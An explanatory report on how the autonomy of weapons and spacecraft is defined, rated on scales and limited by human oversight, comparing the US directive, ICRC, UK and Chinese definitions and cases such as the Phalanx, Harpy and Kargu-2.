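# Human oversight of autonomous weapons and spacecraft: how degrees of autonomy are defined and limited

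## Who does what when a machine helps to find targets or fly a spacecraft

Human oversight of autonomous systems means that people authorise, watch, correct and stop machines that act on their own. In a weapon, the machine's tasks can include finding a target and firing at it. In a spacecraft, they include working out where the craft is, steering it and coping with a failed part. Neither kind of automation is new. In the Second World War, German submarines fired torpedoes that steered themselves towards the noise of a ship's propeller, and satellites have controlled the direction they point in for decades. But armed forces are now handing over more of the work. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, describes a trend towards artificial intelligence in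 targeting, weapons that operate in swarms, and a wider range of targets and settings.

Weapons and spacecraft are both hard for people to oversee because events often happen faster than a person can respond, or where no radio link reaches.

### The targeting sequence

In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that early in the 21st century it would be possible to "find, fix or track, and target" any moving object on the planet. The phrase became an unofficial slogan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), and "engage" and "assess" were added later. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* now calls these six steps the "kill chain" and applies them to targets that appear during operations. Detailed planning for targets known in advance generally starts 72 hours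 before the day of the mission, but all six steps may have to be completed within minutes for a fleeting target.

A slightly finer division gives seven steps: detect, track, identify, select, decide, engage and assess.

Detection means picking an object out of the background. Tracking joins successive detections into a path, so that a crew or a computer can predict where the object will be next. If the sensors lose the track, someone has to find the object again. Machines have long done most of the work in both steps.

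Identification causes more trouble, partly because the word has several meanings. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found at least five in United Nations talks on these weapons. To identify can mean to sense that something is there, to confirm that it is the particular object someone meant to hit, to match it against a stored description of a type of target (a "target profile"), to write that profile beforehand, or to judge that the object is a lawful target. A profile might consist of a radar signature, a shape, a heat pattern or a speed. Machines have matched signals to profiles for decades, while people write the profiles and make the legal judgement. U.S. Air Force doctrine divides identification into steps, first establishing whether an object is friend, foe or neutral, then the type of platform and, where possible, its intent.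 A coded radio reply from an aircraft can help with the first step, but intent is much harder to infer from a radar track.

Selection means choosing which of the identified candidates to attack. In a NATO headquarters, staff work slowly through lists. They propose candidates, check them against the law and the commander's aims, rank those that pass, and keep a separate list of places that nobody may strike. A ship's defensive gun must respond too quickly for this process, so a computer ranks the approaching threats.

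The decision is the approval to use force. First, staff estimate the harm to civilians, match a weapon to the target and obtain any permission the rules require. This stage can take longer than any other part of the chain. Software can speed up the checks, but a person normally gives the approval.

Engagement is the use of force itself, and it is the step with the longest history of automation. The German Zaunkönig ("Wren") torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones to home in on its target. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) point out in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that a submarine captain had still found the ship and chosen to sink it. The homing device only corrected the aim. In the last step, assessment, sensors and analysts determine whether the attack worked and whether to repeat it.

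The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships from missiles and aircraft that have got past other defences, has run nearly the whole sequence by itself since the U.S. Navy first installed it in 1980. The Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021) lists search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment among the functions the gun performs on its own. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute at these targets from a magazine of 1,550, so a full load lasts about twenty seconds. People decide beforehand what will count as a threat, and someone switches on the automatic mode, after which nobody approves each burst.

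Sari argues that no existing system automates the entire process of choosing targets, from searching for new ones to legal approval. A gun like the Phalanx automates only the last steps, against a category of object that people chose in advance. Much of the newer automation is in headquarters. The US programme Project Maven, for example, uses software to detect and label objects in aerial video and satellite images for human analysts. This is a decision-support system, which is software that proposes targets or actions for a person to approve and applies no force itself. It differs greatly from a weapon in law, because the rules on weapons do not automatically apply to an analyst's tool. The practical difference may be smaller, since in some cases the person only confirms what the software proposes.

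### The spacecraft control sequence

Flying a spacecraft involves a comparable chain: sense, estimate position, plan, manoeuvre and recover from faults.

The first step in flying a spacecraft is sensing. Star trackers, small cameras with a catalogue of stars, measure which way the craft points, and gyroscopes measure how fast it turns. In low orbit, a satellite-navigation receiver can supply its position. Close to another object, the craft also needs cameras, radar or a laser rangefinder to measure the object's distance and direction.

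No sensor is perfect, so software blends each reading with a prediction. It takes the last estimate, calculates from the laws of motion what the value should be now, and then moves part of the way towards the new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much to trust the measurement relative to the prediction. If the prediction puts another satellite 100 metres away, the rangefinder reads 90 metres, and K is 0.3, the new estimate is 97 metres. Real systems apply the same principle to many quantities at once. In either case, a false but plausible reading throws the estimate off, and the craft then steers precisely to the wrong place.

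Planning turns the estimate into a list of actions that specifies which thrusters to fire, when and for how long. Traditionally, engineers on the ground did this and sent up a list of timed commands. The craft then carries out the manoeuvre, using thrusters to change its path and internal spinning wheels to change which way it points. Throughout, onboard fault-recovery software compares temperatures, voltages and pointing errors with set limits and can switch to a backup unit. If that fails, the craft usually enters safe mode, in which it points its solar panels at the Sun, stops all but essential work and waits for instructions.

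Spacecraft have held their orientation, carried out stored commands and entered safe mode on their own for decades, because nobody on the ground could do these things in time. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a controller on Earth cannot steer a landing there. People continued to do the planning and diagnose faults for longer.

### Automated, autonomous and the loop

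Engineers often rank machines from simple to complex. Scharre and Horowitz describe three common labels. An automatic device gives a simple mechanical response, like a trip wire. An automated one follows more elaborate rules, like a programmable thermostat. Some writers reserve "autonomous" for machines whose behaviour nobody can predict directly from the code. No clear boundary separates the three, and complexity is a poor guide to who is in charge. A landmine is a simple device, yet once armed it needs no person to set it off.

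The word "autonomous" is more useful when tied to a task. A function is automated if a machine carries it out by rules people have set. A machine is autonomous with respect to a task if, once someone has activated it, it does that task without further human input. Its degree of autonomy is how much of a stated task it does without a person, under stated conditions. For example, a car can be autonomous in driving to an address that a person has chosen.

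Most of the argument about autonomy in weapons concerns two tasks, selecting a target and applying force to it. The ICRC introduced the term "critical functions" for these tasks in 2014 to separate them from navigation, communications and other functions that raise fewer legal and ethical worries. The US defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator. This definition excludes a missile that only navigates by itself to a target someone has chosen.

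Governments have not agreed on the list of functions. They negotiate in an expert group under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Sari traces the changes in the group's wording. A 2019 conclusion referred to autonomy in "identification, selection or engagement", while the draft of June 2026 covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage" a target. Changing "or" to "and" would cover fewer weapons, because a system would have to do all three things to count, rather than any one of them.

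Three common phrases describe the person's role. With a person *in the loop*, the machine waits for approval of each action. With a person *on the loop*, the machine acts without waiting for approval, and the person can only watch and veto. With people *out of the loop*, nobody takes part after activation. The Israeli Harpy, a small aircraft that doubles as a bomb, is an example of the third arrangement. It searches an area for radar signals, compares them with a library of hostile ones and dives on a match. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) links the three phrases to US weapon categories, which are based on the operator's role rather than the machine's sophistication.

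Phrases such as "in the loop" are useful, but they can overstate the person's role. Scharre and Horowitz describe a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot cannot see the target and relies on a computer to identify it, typically from radar data. In their example, the pilot also cannot call the missile back after launch. The pilot is in the loop because he or she chose the target, but that choice was based almost entirely on information from the computer.

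That makes the human-machine interface important. It consists of the displays, alarms and controls through which a person follows and directs a system. The US Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for instance one that shows which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. A satellite controller's screens show measurements from the craft, some of them minutes or hours old, and a queue of commands waiting to be sent.

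### What an attacker must do by law

The law of war puts three duties on people who attack. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting, civilian objects, or people who are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. Proportionality forbids attacks that they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them, among other things, to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to call off the attack if it turns out not to be.

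Lawyers disagree about when a person using an autonomous weapon must verify its targets. The ICRC holds that, before activating the weapon, users must assess every strike it might carry out, because they will not choose the individual targets afterwards. Sari replies that nobody can complete the check that early, because the duty concerns the actual object under attack and no one yet knows which object that will be. If Sari is right, part of the verification happens after activation, when only the machine is at work.

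### Two examples: an air-defence battery and an inspection satellite

An air-defence battery, for example, might protect a town and an airfield with a radar, a computer, interceptor missiles and a small crew. Friendly aircraft and airliners use the same airspace. In one mode the crew must approve each launch, while in the other the battery fires at anything that meets the criteria for an incoming missile unless the crew stops it. A missile detected 60 kilometres away and travelling at one kilometre a second will land in a minute. If an interceptor needs half that time to reach it, the crew has thirty seconds to recognise the threat and act, and several missiles may arrive together.

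In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing supervised defensive weapons, such as the land-based Patriot and the ship-based Aegis. They acknowledged that the crew may not be able to prevent a wrong shot, but said it can prevent further ones. Because the crew sits next to the equipment, it can also physically intervene if the software fails.

The second example is an inspection satellite approaching a dead satellite that is tumbling in low orbit and sends no signals. The inspection satellite has to measure distance and rotation with its own cameras and laser, close in to a few tens of metres, take pictures and leave. Controllers have set hold points along the route, where the craft waits for permission to continue. They have also loaded an escape manoeuvre, which the craft can perform by itself if its estimates of distance and rotation stop making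 sense. A collision could destroy both satellites and scatter debris across other orbits.

A spacecraft moving at five centimetres a second takes ten minutes to cover the last 30 metres. A single ground station can stay in contact with a satellite in low orbit for roughly the same time before it drops below the horizon. If something goes wrong just after that, the controllers may have enough time to decide what to do but no way to send a command.

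The ICRC's *Autonomy, Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2019) argues that the need for direct human control grows with the complexity of the task and the surroundings. The two examples, a crowded sky and a tumbling satellite, are both complex settings, but direct control is hard to arrange there because the person has very little time or no communications link.

Anyone who builds, buys or regulates such machines needs to work out how to describe a system's autonomy and how to limit it. Describing it is difficult because the degree of autonomy changes from one task to the next and because, as Tan (2026) complained in July in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Limiting it raises the question of how to set bounds beforehand on what the system may act on, where, for how long and how often,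 so that it stays within them when nobody can step in.

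## Scales that number the degrees of autonomy

Engineers have been trying since the 1970s to quantify how much a machine does without a person. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Commands to a vehicle without a cable travel as sound, at about 1,500 metres a second, so an operator three kilometres away waits about four seconds to learn the result of a movement. Some steps in welding and similar jobs need correcting faster than that, so a computer on the vehicle has to handle them, and the designer has to decide what to leave to the operator.

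Sheridan and Verplank listed ten ways to divide a single step of a job between a person and a computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) kept the numbers but changed several of the definitions, so "level 3" alone can mean two different things.

| Level | 1978 list | 2000 list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person does everything up to handing the job over for the computer to carry out | Computer gives no help |
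| 2 | Computer helps by working out the options | Computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | Computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Computer chooses an action, which the person may or may not carry out | Computer suggests one option |
| 5 | Computer chooses, and acts if the person approves | Computer acts on its suggestion if the person approves |
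| 6 | Computer chooses, and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | Computer gives the person a restricted time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Computer does the whole job and always tells the person afterwards | Computer acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | As 7, but tells the person only if asked | Computer acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | As 7, but tells the person only if it decides to | Computer acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
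| 10 | Computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person | Computer decides everything and ignores the person |

For weapons, the change at level 6 matters most. A missile battery that gives its crew five seconds to object meets the later definition but hardly meets the earlier one, which required plenty of time to object.

The numbers only rank the levels. If the operator fails to answer, nothing happens at level 5, but at level 6 the machine goes ahead. Moving from 7 to 8 changes only whether the computer reports an action unasked. It would make no sense to average such steps, or to call level 8 twice as autonomous as level 4.

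### Separate ratings for separate functions

Parasuraman and colleagues also replaced a system's single overall rating with separate ratings, from fully manual to fully automatic, for four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. The ten levels describe how an action is chosen. In acquiring information, automation ranges from pointing a sensor, to sorting or highlighting what the sensor finds, to filtering the findings so that the operator never sees what the machine has dropped. An air-defence crew may therefore make the final decision on every launch and still depend on software for the list of possible targets.

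They intended the model to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They also warned that automation changes a person's work and can require new coordination, so designers cannot assume that the operator's remaining tasks will stay the same.

In the 2000s the US standards agency, NIST, ran 17 workshops that produced a more elaborate framework called ALFUS, short for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems. The participants pointed out that a washing machine runs its cycle without human help, yet few people would call it highly autonomous. So they rated machines on three axes: mission complexity, environmental difficulty and independence from people.

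A mission counts as more complex if it involves more subtasks, more cooperation with other vehicles or more replanning. The group proposed rating the environment by dividing the number of moves open to a robot by the number that would serve its task. On a flat, empty field every move will do, so the ratio is 1. If only one direction in eight is passable, the ratio is 8. A bridge barely wider than the robot also gives a ratio of 1, so the group proposed a separate rating for how tight the fit is.

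A machine's independence depends partly on how much of the mission the operator spends intervening and how much of the plan people wrote. A reference table runs from 0, for remote control, to 10, for a machine that needs almost no human interaction. Around level 4, a person approves decisions and interacts for 36 to 65 per cent of the time. Around level 7, the machine informs people, who set broad goals and interact for 6 to 35 per cent of the time.

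The arithmetic is shakier than the tables suggest. In NIST's worked example, a subtask scores 6 on one measure with a weight of 1, and 8 on another with a weight of 1.2:

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

This formula divides by the number of measures instead of the sum of the weights, so two scores of 10 would come to 11 on a scale that stops at 10. The group had not settled whether the weights should add up to a fixed total. It also did not trust a single overall score. A machine rated 2 for its mission, 5 for its environment and 8 for its independence has the same total as one rated 7, 2 and 6, although the first does simple jobs with little help and the second does hard jobs in easy places. For some measures, the 2007 document has "to be defined" where the scale should be. NIST's web page, *Autonomy Levels For Unmanned Systems* (2010), now carries a notice that it is no longer being updated.

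### Sharkey's levels of control over weapons

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey approached the problem from the other side and numbered the degrees of human control. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, wrote for the governments discussing autonomous weapons at the UN, as chair of a group that campaigns for limits on military robots. He adapted earlier research on supervising machines into five levels and passed judgement on each:

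1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. This is his ideal.
2. A program lists targets and a person chooses among them. He would accept this if the person has enough time and attention to deliberate.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack. He rejects this because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice in place of checking it.
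4. A program selects a target and a person has a restricted time to veto. He rejects this because the attack goes ahead by default.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement. He rejects this too.

Sharkey's line between levels 2 and 3 is the contentious one, because most people would consider "a person must approve" firm control. He relies on an experiment by Mary Cummings with an interface for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendation became significantly less accurate when the recommendation was wrong. This is good evidence that people approve bad advice, but weaker evidence for drawing the line exactly between those two levels, because Sharkey himself expects people to take the top item on a ranked list unless they have time to think.

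Small changes in wording also move weapons between levels. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) borrowed the scale, but in their level 4 a person supervises the program and can override its choices or abort the attack. They don't mention a time limit or a chance to object before the weapon fires.

### Three meanings of one word

Scharre and Horowitz think that people who argue about levels of autonomy are often talking about different things. "Autonomy" can refer to the relationship between person and machine (in, on or out of the loop), to the machine's complexity, or to the type of decision it makes. These vary independently. A toaster and a landmine are equally simple and both run unattended, but they make different types of decision. A machine can also become more intelligent without being given more to decide, as when a thermostat learns a household's habits but still controls only the heating.

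*Autonomy of Weapon Systems* (Alwardt and Krüger, 2016) uses numbers to rate weapons on a similar set of dimensions. It rates human control from 1 (total) to 4 (none), "system intelligence" from 1 to 7, and the complexity of the surroundings from 1 to 4. An anti-personnel mine scored 4 for human control and 1 for intelligence, while the Phalanx ship-defence gun scored 3 for control and 4 for intelligence. Of the four weapons rated, the mine is both the least controlled and the least intelligent, which a single scale could not show.

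Alwardt and Krüger's score for the cruise missile is more puzzling. They gave it a 1, total control, because they count actions that people program in advance as controlled. But people also fix a mine's trigger in advance. The difference must lie in who determines when and against what the weapon acts, which the score alone can't explain. They describe their figures as estimates and the scales as a first attempt.

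### The air-defence battery on each scale

To test the scales, suppose the battery that protects a town and an airfield has three modes. In manual mode, the computer picks out a threat and the crew must approve the launch. In veto mode, the battery announces a launch and fires unless the crew objects. In automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets its criteria and reports afterwards, and the crew can only switch it off. The ratings below come from matching these modes to each scale's wording.

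| Scale | Manual | Veto | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1 to 10 | 5 | 6, if there is plenty of time | 7 |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, choosing only, 1 to 10 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| ALFUS (NIST), independence only, 0 to 10 | About 4 by the crew's role, 7 to 10 by time spent | About 7 | 7 or more |
| Sharkey, 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini, 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 or 5 |
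| Scharre and Horowitz, relationship only | In the loop | On the loop | On the loop |
| Alwardt and Krüger, control only, 1 to 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Sharkey's scale puts automatic mode at the top, while Sheridan and Verplank put it at level 7 of 10 and kept levels 8 to 10 for computers that tell people less and less. Those extra levels suit an undersea robot, whose operator may care a good deal about what it reports, but with a weapon it is more urgent to establish who can stop it.

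Scharre and Horowitz's terms group the veto and automatic modes together because the crew can watch and intervene in both. But the crew has a chance to stop the first shot in veto mode, and only later shots in automatic mode. That difference is critical if the computer mistakes an airliner for a missile, because the first shot could kill the passengers.

ALFUS can give the same mode of operation very different ratings. If staring at a screen does not count as interaction, a crew member who spends ten seconds of an eight-hour watch approving one launch has interacted with the battery for about 0.03 per cent of the time, which would put manual mode close to 10. Over the thirty seconds of the engagement alone, the share rises to a third and the rating falls to about 7, so an assessor can change the rating by choosing when the mission starts. Judged by the crew's role, which is to approve decisions,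 the same mode rates about 4.

The table omits much of the battery's automation because it is the same in every mode. The radar acquires the information, the computer analyses it, and the interceptor carries out the attack. Three of Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions are therefore highly automatic even in the mode called manual, and the crew's switch affects only the fourth, decision selection. Environmental complexity, one of the ALFUS axes, also stays the same because the sky is just as crowded in each mode.

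### The case against levels

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, recommended giving up on levels. Its briefing slides read "Abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy". The Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) objected that levels direct attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. Levels also suggest that a vehicle will stay at one of them for an entire mission. The Board was not opposed to autonomy itself and thought that the Pentagon was underusing it, according to FAS's *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*.

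The Board proposed replacing levels with a framework of three facets, which the Pentagon's research managers were still presenting three years later, for example in Bornstein's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015). Designers would describe who controls what at each level of command, how the division of work changes during a mission, and what trade-offs the design involves. The framework fits the battery fairly well, because a crew may start the day approving each launch and switch to automatic when a large raid appears, perhaps on the orders of a commander many kilometres away. A single rating such as "level 5" would not describe both modes and would leave out the commander's role.

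Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues made a broader criticism in a 2013 article on seven "deadly myths" of autonomous systems. The myths include the ideas that autonomy has a single dimension and that levels of autonomy give a sound scientific basis for planning new systems. They distinguished self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to look after itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. An inspection satellite that can fly an entire approach unaided, but has to wait for permission at each hold point, is highly self-sufficient but has little self-directedness. Bradshaw and colleagues also rejected the idea that a machine can take over a person's share of the work without changing the rest. People and machines still depend on each other for information and help, which a scale of independence leaves out.

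Levels of autonomy also may not predict how people will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex plants, agreed with the engineer David Kaber that existing models of levels may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They wanted researchers to study the settings designers actually face rather than artificial laboratory tasks. If they are right, a regulator cannot infer from "level 5" alone that an operator will catch more errors than at level 6.

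In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen questions whether any machine is fully autonomous. He draws on the economist Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that people reason sensibly, but only about a simplified picture of the world. Schraagen argues that machines likewise act by themselves only within a simplified picture that people have supplied. He distinguishes platform autonomy, the ability to select and attack targets, from mission autonomy, which concerns what the system should do and within what constraints. People, often hundreds of them, make the mission decisions over months of design, testing and target planning. In his view, guided missiles, close-in guns and loitering munitions such as the Harpy differ in how tightly people have bound them, with no sharp line between them.

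This is a useful reminder that people exercise much of their control over a weapon before activating it. But Schraagen goes too far in concluding that a loitering munition is "under human control" because people programmed its target parameters. People also choose where to bury a landmine and how much weight will set it off, but they can't control who steps on it. Schraagen answers that looking only at what happens after activation is like blaming a nurse for a medication error caused by the hospital's organisation. But people investigating the hospital would still need to find out what happened at the bedside.

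### What a number can still do

Most of these objections concern scales that rate a whole machine, but Sheridan and Verplank intended their levels to describe a single step of a job. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the levels were a reply to the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and that they were never intended as design guidance in the 1978 report.

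A level is informative if it is stated for a particular function and set of conditions. For example, a specification might state that in automatic mode, against objects approaching the airfield at more than 800 metres a second, the choice of target is at level 7 of the 2000 list. A buyer can test that, but would need to measure separately how often the battery picks the wrong object and whether the crew understands the report. European spacecraft engineers already grade functions separately, with different levels for carrying out the mission and for handling faults.

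Amoroso and Tamburrini similarly use levels as half of an if-then rule. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon will perform its tasks. The "then" part sets which of the five levels of shared control the law would require. The same weapon could therefore need human approval for each shot over a town but only human supervision over open sea. The "if" part is the hard part to write, and the levels do not help with that.

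Some recent writers still treat functions separately but do not number the degrees of autonomy. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (US National Defense University, 2025), Annett and Giordano ask developers to state which functions are autonomous, within what limits, and how those limits will work in practice. Software that gathers intelligence or classifies sensor data could have more latitude, while choosing and attacking a target would require a person's immediate evaluation and approval.

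Annett and Giordano's proposal also includes requirements that the older scales leave out. The system would record its decisions and its operators' actions for later review. It would signal every anomaly early enough for someone to respond before any harm followed. Designers, commanders and field supervisors would each be accountable for a defined part of the result. Annett and Giordano report no trial of these requirements.

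Taken literally, the approval requirement would allow the air-defence battery to operate only in manual mode. Annett and Giordano accept that human judgement causes some delay, but argue that the delay allows better discernment. They do not say how much delay a defence can tolerate, and a crew facing several missiles at once has thirty seconds to deal with all of them.

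## How governments sort weapons by autonomy, and the cases that do not fit

Governments usually sort weapons into a few named categories rather than on numbered scales. The most detailed set is in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. It replaced a 2012 version, and Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, judged that the revision clarified the policy more than it changed it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days, but no new version had been publicly released by early December 2026, so the definitions below are from the 2023 directive.

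### The three US categories

The directive calls a weapon system autonomous if, "once activated", it can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator.

The words "once activated" mean that what people do beforehand does not affect whether a weapon counts as autonomous. A weapon that finds its own target after activation is autonomous even if a crew chose the type of target, drew a search area on a map and picked the hour of launch.

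The directive's glossary defines "selecting" a target as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. This combines identification and selection, which targeting staffs treat as separate steps. The glossary does not define "engage", but the directive covers non-lethal as well as lethal force, and "non-kinetic" force as well as explosions and impacts, so a device that burns out a drone's electronics with microwaves could count. An "operator" is a person, so approval by a second computer would not make a weapon less autonomous.

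Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous ones. They select and engage targets by themselves, but are designed to let operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon fails. The definition does not specify how much damage is acceptable or how much time operators must have to intervene.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may independently acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in on the target, as long as a person decides which targets to attack.

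Homing missiles that find their target only after launch can also count as semi-autonomous, depending more on how the crew fires them than on how they are built. Such a missile flies towards a ship and then switches on a seeker that covers a limited patch of sea. For the missile to qualify, the crew has to fire it in a way that makes it as likely as possible that the chosen ship is the only target in that patch. If the crew fired the same missile into a busy strait to hit any ship it found, they would be using it as an autonomous weapon.

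The directive defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla. A general class or type of target, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. An officer who sends a drone against the eight tanks beside a bridge has selected a specific target group. If the officer instead sends it against any tank of a given model in the valley, the drone selects the targets and is therefore autonomous.

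The directive does not apply to:

- cyber capabilities
- unarmed platforms
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually, for instance by laser or wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

Some of these exclusions follow from the definitions, since an unguided shell selects nothing and a person steers a wire-guided missile to its target. The exclusion of mines is harder to explain, but it may be because they already had their own rules. The last exclusion has the widest consequences, because it leaves out software that finds targets but is not part of a weapon.

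### Broad and narrow definitions

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The weapon triggers itself when its sensors detect something that matches a target profile, and the user does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The definition has no exception for mines.

China's definition is much narrower. In a position paper for the CCW expert group in April 2018, it listed five basic features of a lethal autonomous weapon. The weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill. No person intervenes or has control at any point in its task. Nobody can stop it once it has started. It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect. In 2022 China used similar features to describe "unacceptable" autonomous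 weapons. It said acceptable ones may be highly autonomous, but people can suspend them at any time.

The Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts for radars, is an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition but not by China's. Its users choose an area and a library of radar signals but not the radar it will hit, which is enough to meet the ICRC's definition. It falls outside China's because it attacks only radars that match its library and does not learn. A landmine comes closer to China's definition, since it arguably has every feature except the ability to learn. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five features in China's definition, because it would endanger their own soldiers, so a ban based on that definition would require them to give up very little.

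Britain's Ministry of Defence also defined autonomy narrowly, but in a different way. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, its 2017 doctrine publication, reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that can understand higher-level intent and work out how to achieve it. Under that definition, the Harpy was only automated. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition differed from those of other governments. The ministry has since moved closer to them, and its 2022 policy on military AI rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". But in 2023 another Lords committee found that the ministry still had no working definition, partly because it feared that a narrow one would soon be out of date.

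Applying the wording of each definition to four weapons gives these results:

| Weapon | US directive (2023) | ICRC | UK doctrine (2017) | China (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torpedo homing on a ship the captain chose | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Phalanx ship-defence gun in automatic mode | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
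| Harpy | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Anti-personnel mine | Excluded | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous, because it cannot learn |

The text under discussion in the CCW is closer to the American and Red Cross definitions. The expert group drafting it is known as the GGE on LAWS. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. An earlier draft had only "select and engage". Which functions to include was one of the most debated issues at a 2025 session, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

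According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said at the group's final session in 2026 that a weapon still fits the group's description if people specify only a category of targets and the weapon itself determines which objects in that category to attack. The US directive sets the same boundary, and the Harpy counts as autonomous under both. In a working paper that August, the ICRC (2026) called the group's description workable and urged states not to narrow it.

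### Recent weapons that are hard to place

The Harpy is easy to classify. Tan points out that it could already detect and destroy radars by itself in the early 1990s. Recent drones are harder, often because the public record does not show whether a person or the weapon chose the target.

In June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopters in Operation Spiderweb. According to Tan, the drones could correct their flight path after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision, and detonate on impact. Operators still picked the final target groups, which makes the drones semi-autonomous under the US directive, although they carried out much of the attack themselves.

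The evidence on the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, is less clear. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council said that Libyan government forces had used it against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

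The missing data link does not settle whether the Kargu-2 was used autonomously in Libya. A drone that loses contact while diving at a truck its operator picked is semi-autonomous, while one sent out of radio range to look for trucks is autonomous. The two attacks could look identical from the ground, and the public accounts do not establish which one took place.

Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition, in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and it can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator. If so, it belongs in the same US category as the Harpy, though it recognises targets using AI, while the Harpy recognises them by their radar signals.

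*Defining Autonomy*, by two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, calls the V2U "fully autonomous" but also says that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy. These statements are easier to reconcile if the second applies a stricter standard. Under that standard, a drone must receive only a goal, then plan its route, navigate without satellite signals, find the target and choose how to strike it. The US directive's definition requires only that a weapon select and engage targets, so a drone that follows a route planned by a person can meet it.

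A Ukrainian test in 2024 is easier to classify, if the maker's account is accurate. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that ten drones hit a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. The drones' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that AI had identified the targets and that "everything will be dead" in the selected area. People had chosen the area but no particular target within it, so the drones were autonomous under both the US and ICRC definitions.

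The Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril, could fit any of the three US categories. Tan reports that they can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a swarm, so by some measures they could count as autonomous. Anduril has marketed them as having an "operator on the loop", which suggests the operator-supervised category. But in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said that once the drone has found a potential target, the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack, which would make the Altius semi-autonomous when used that way.

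### A tank formation that scatters

A weapon's category may not hold for the whole flight, even when it is clear what a person selected. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. At launch, the swarm is semi-autonomous because an officer has selected the tanks, which are a specific target group. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to seek cover, and it is unclear whether the drones should search for them one by one.

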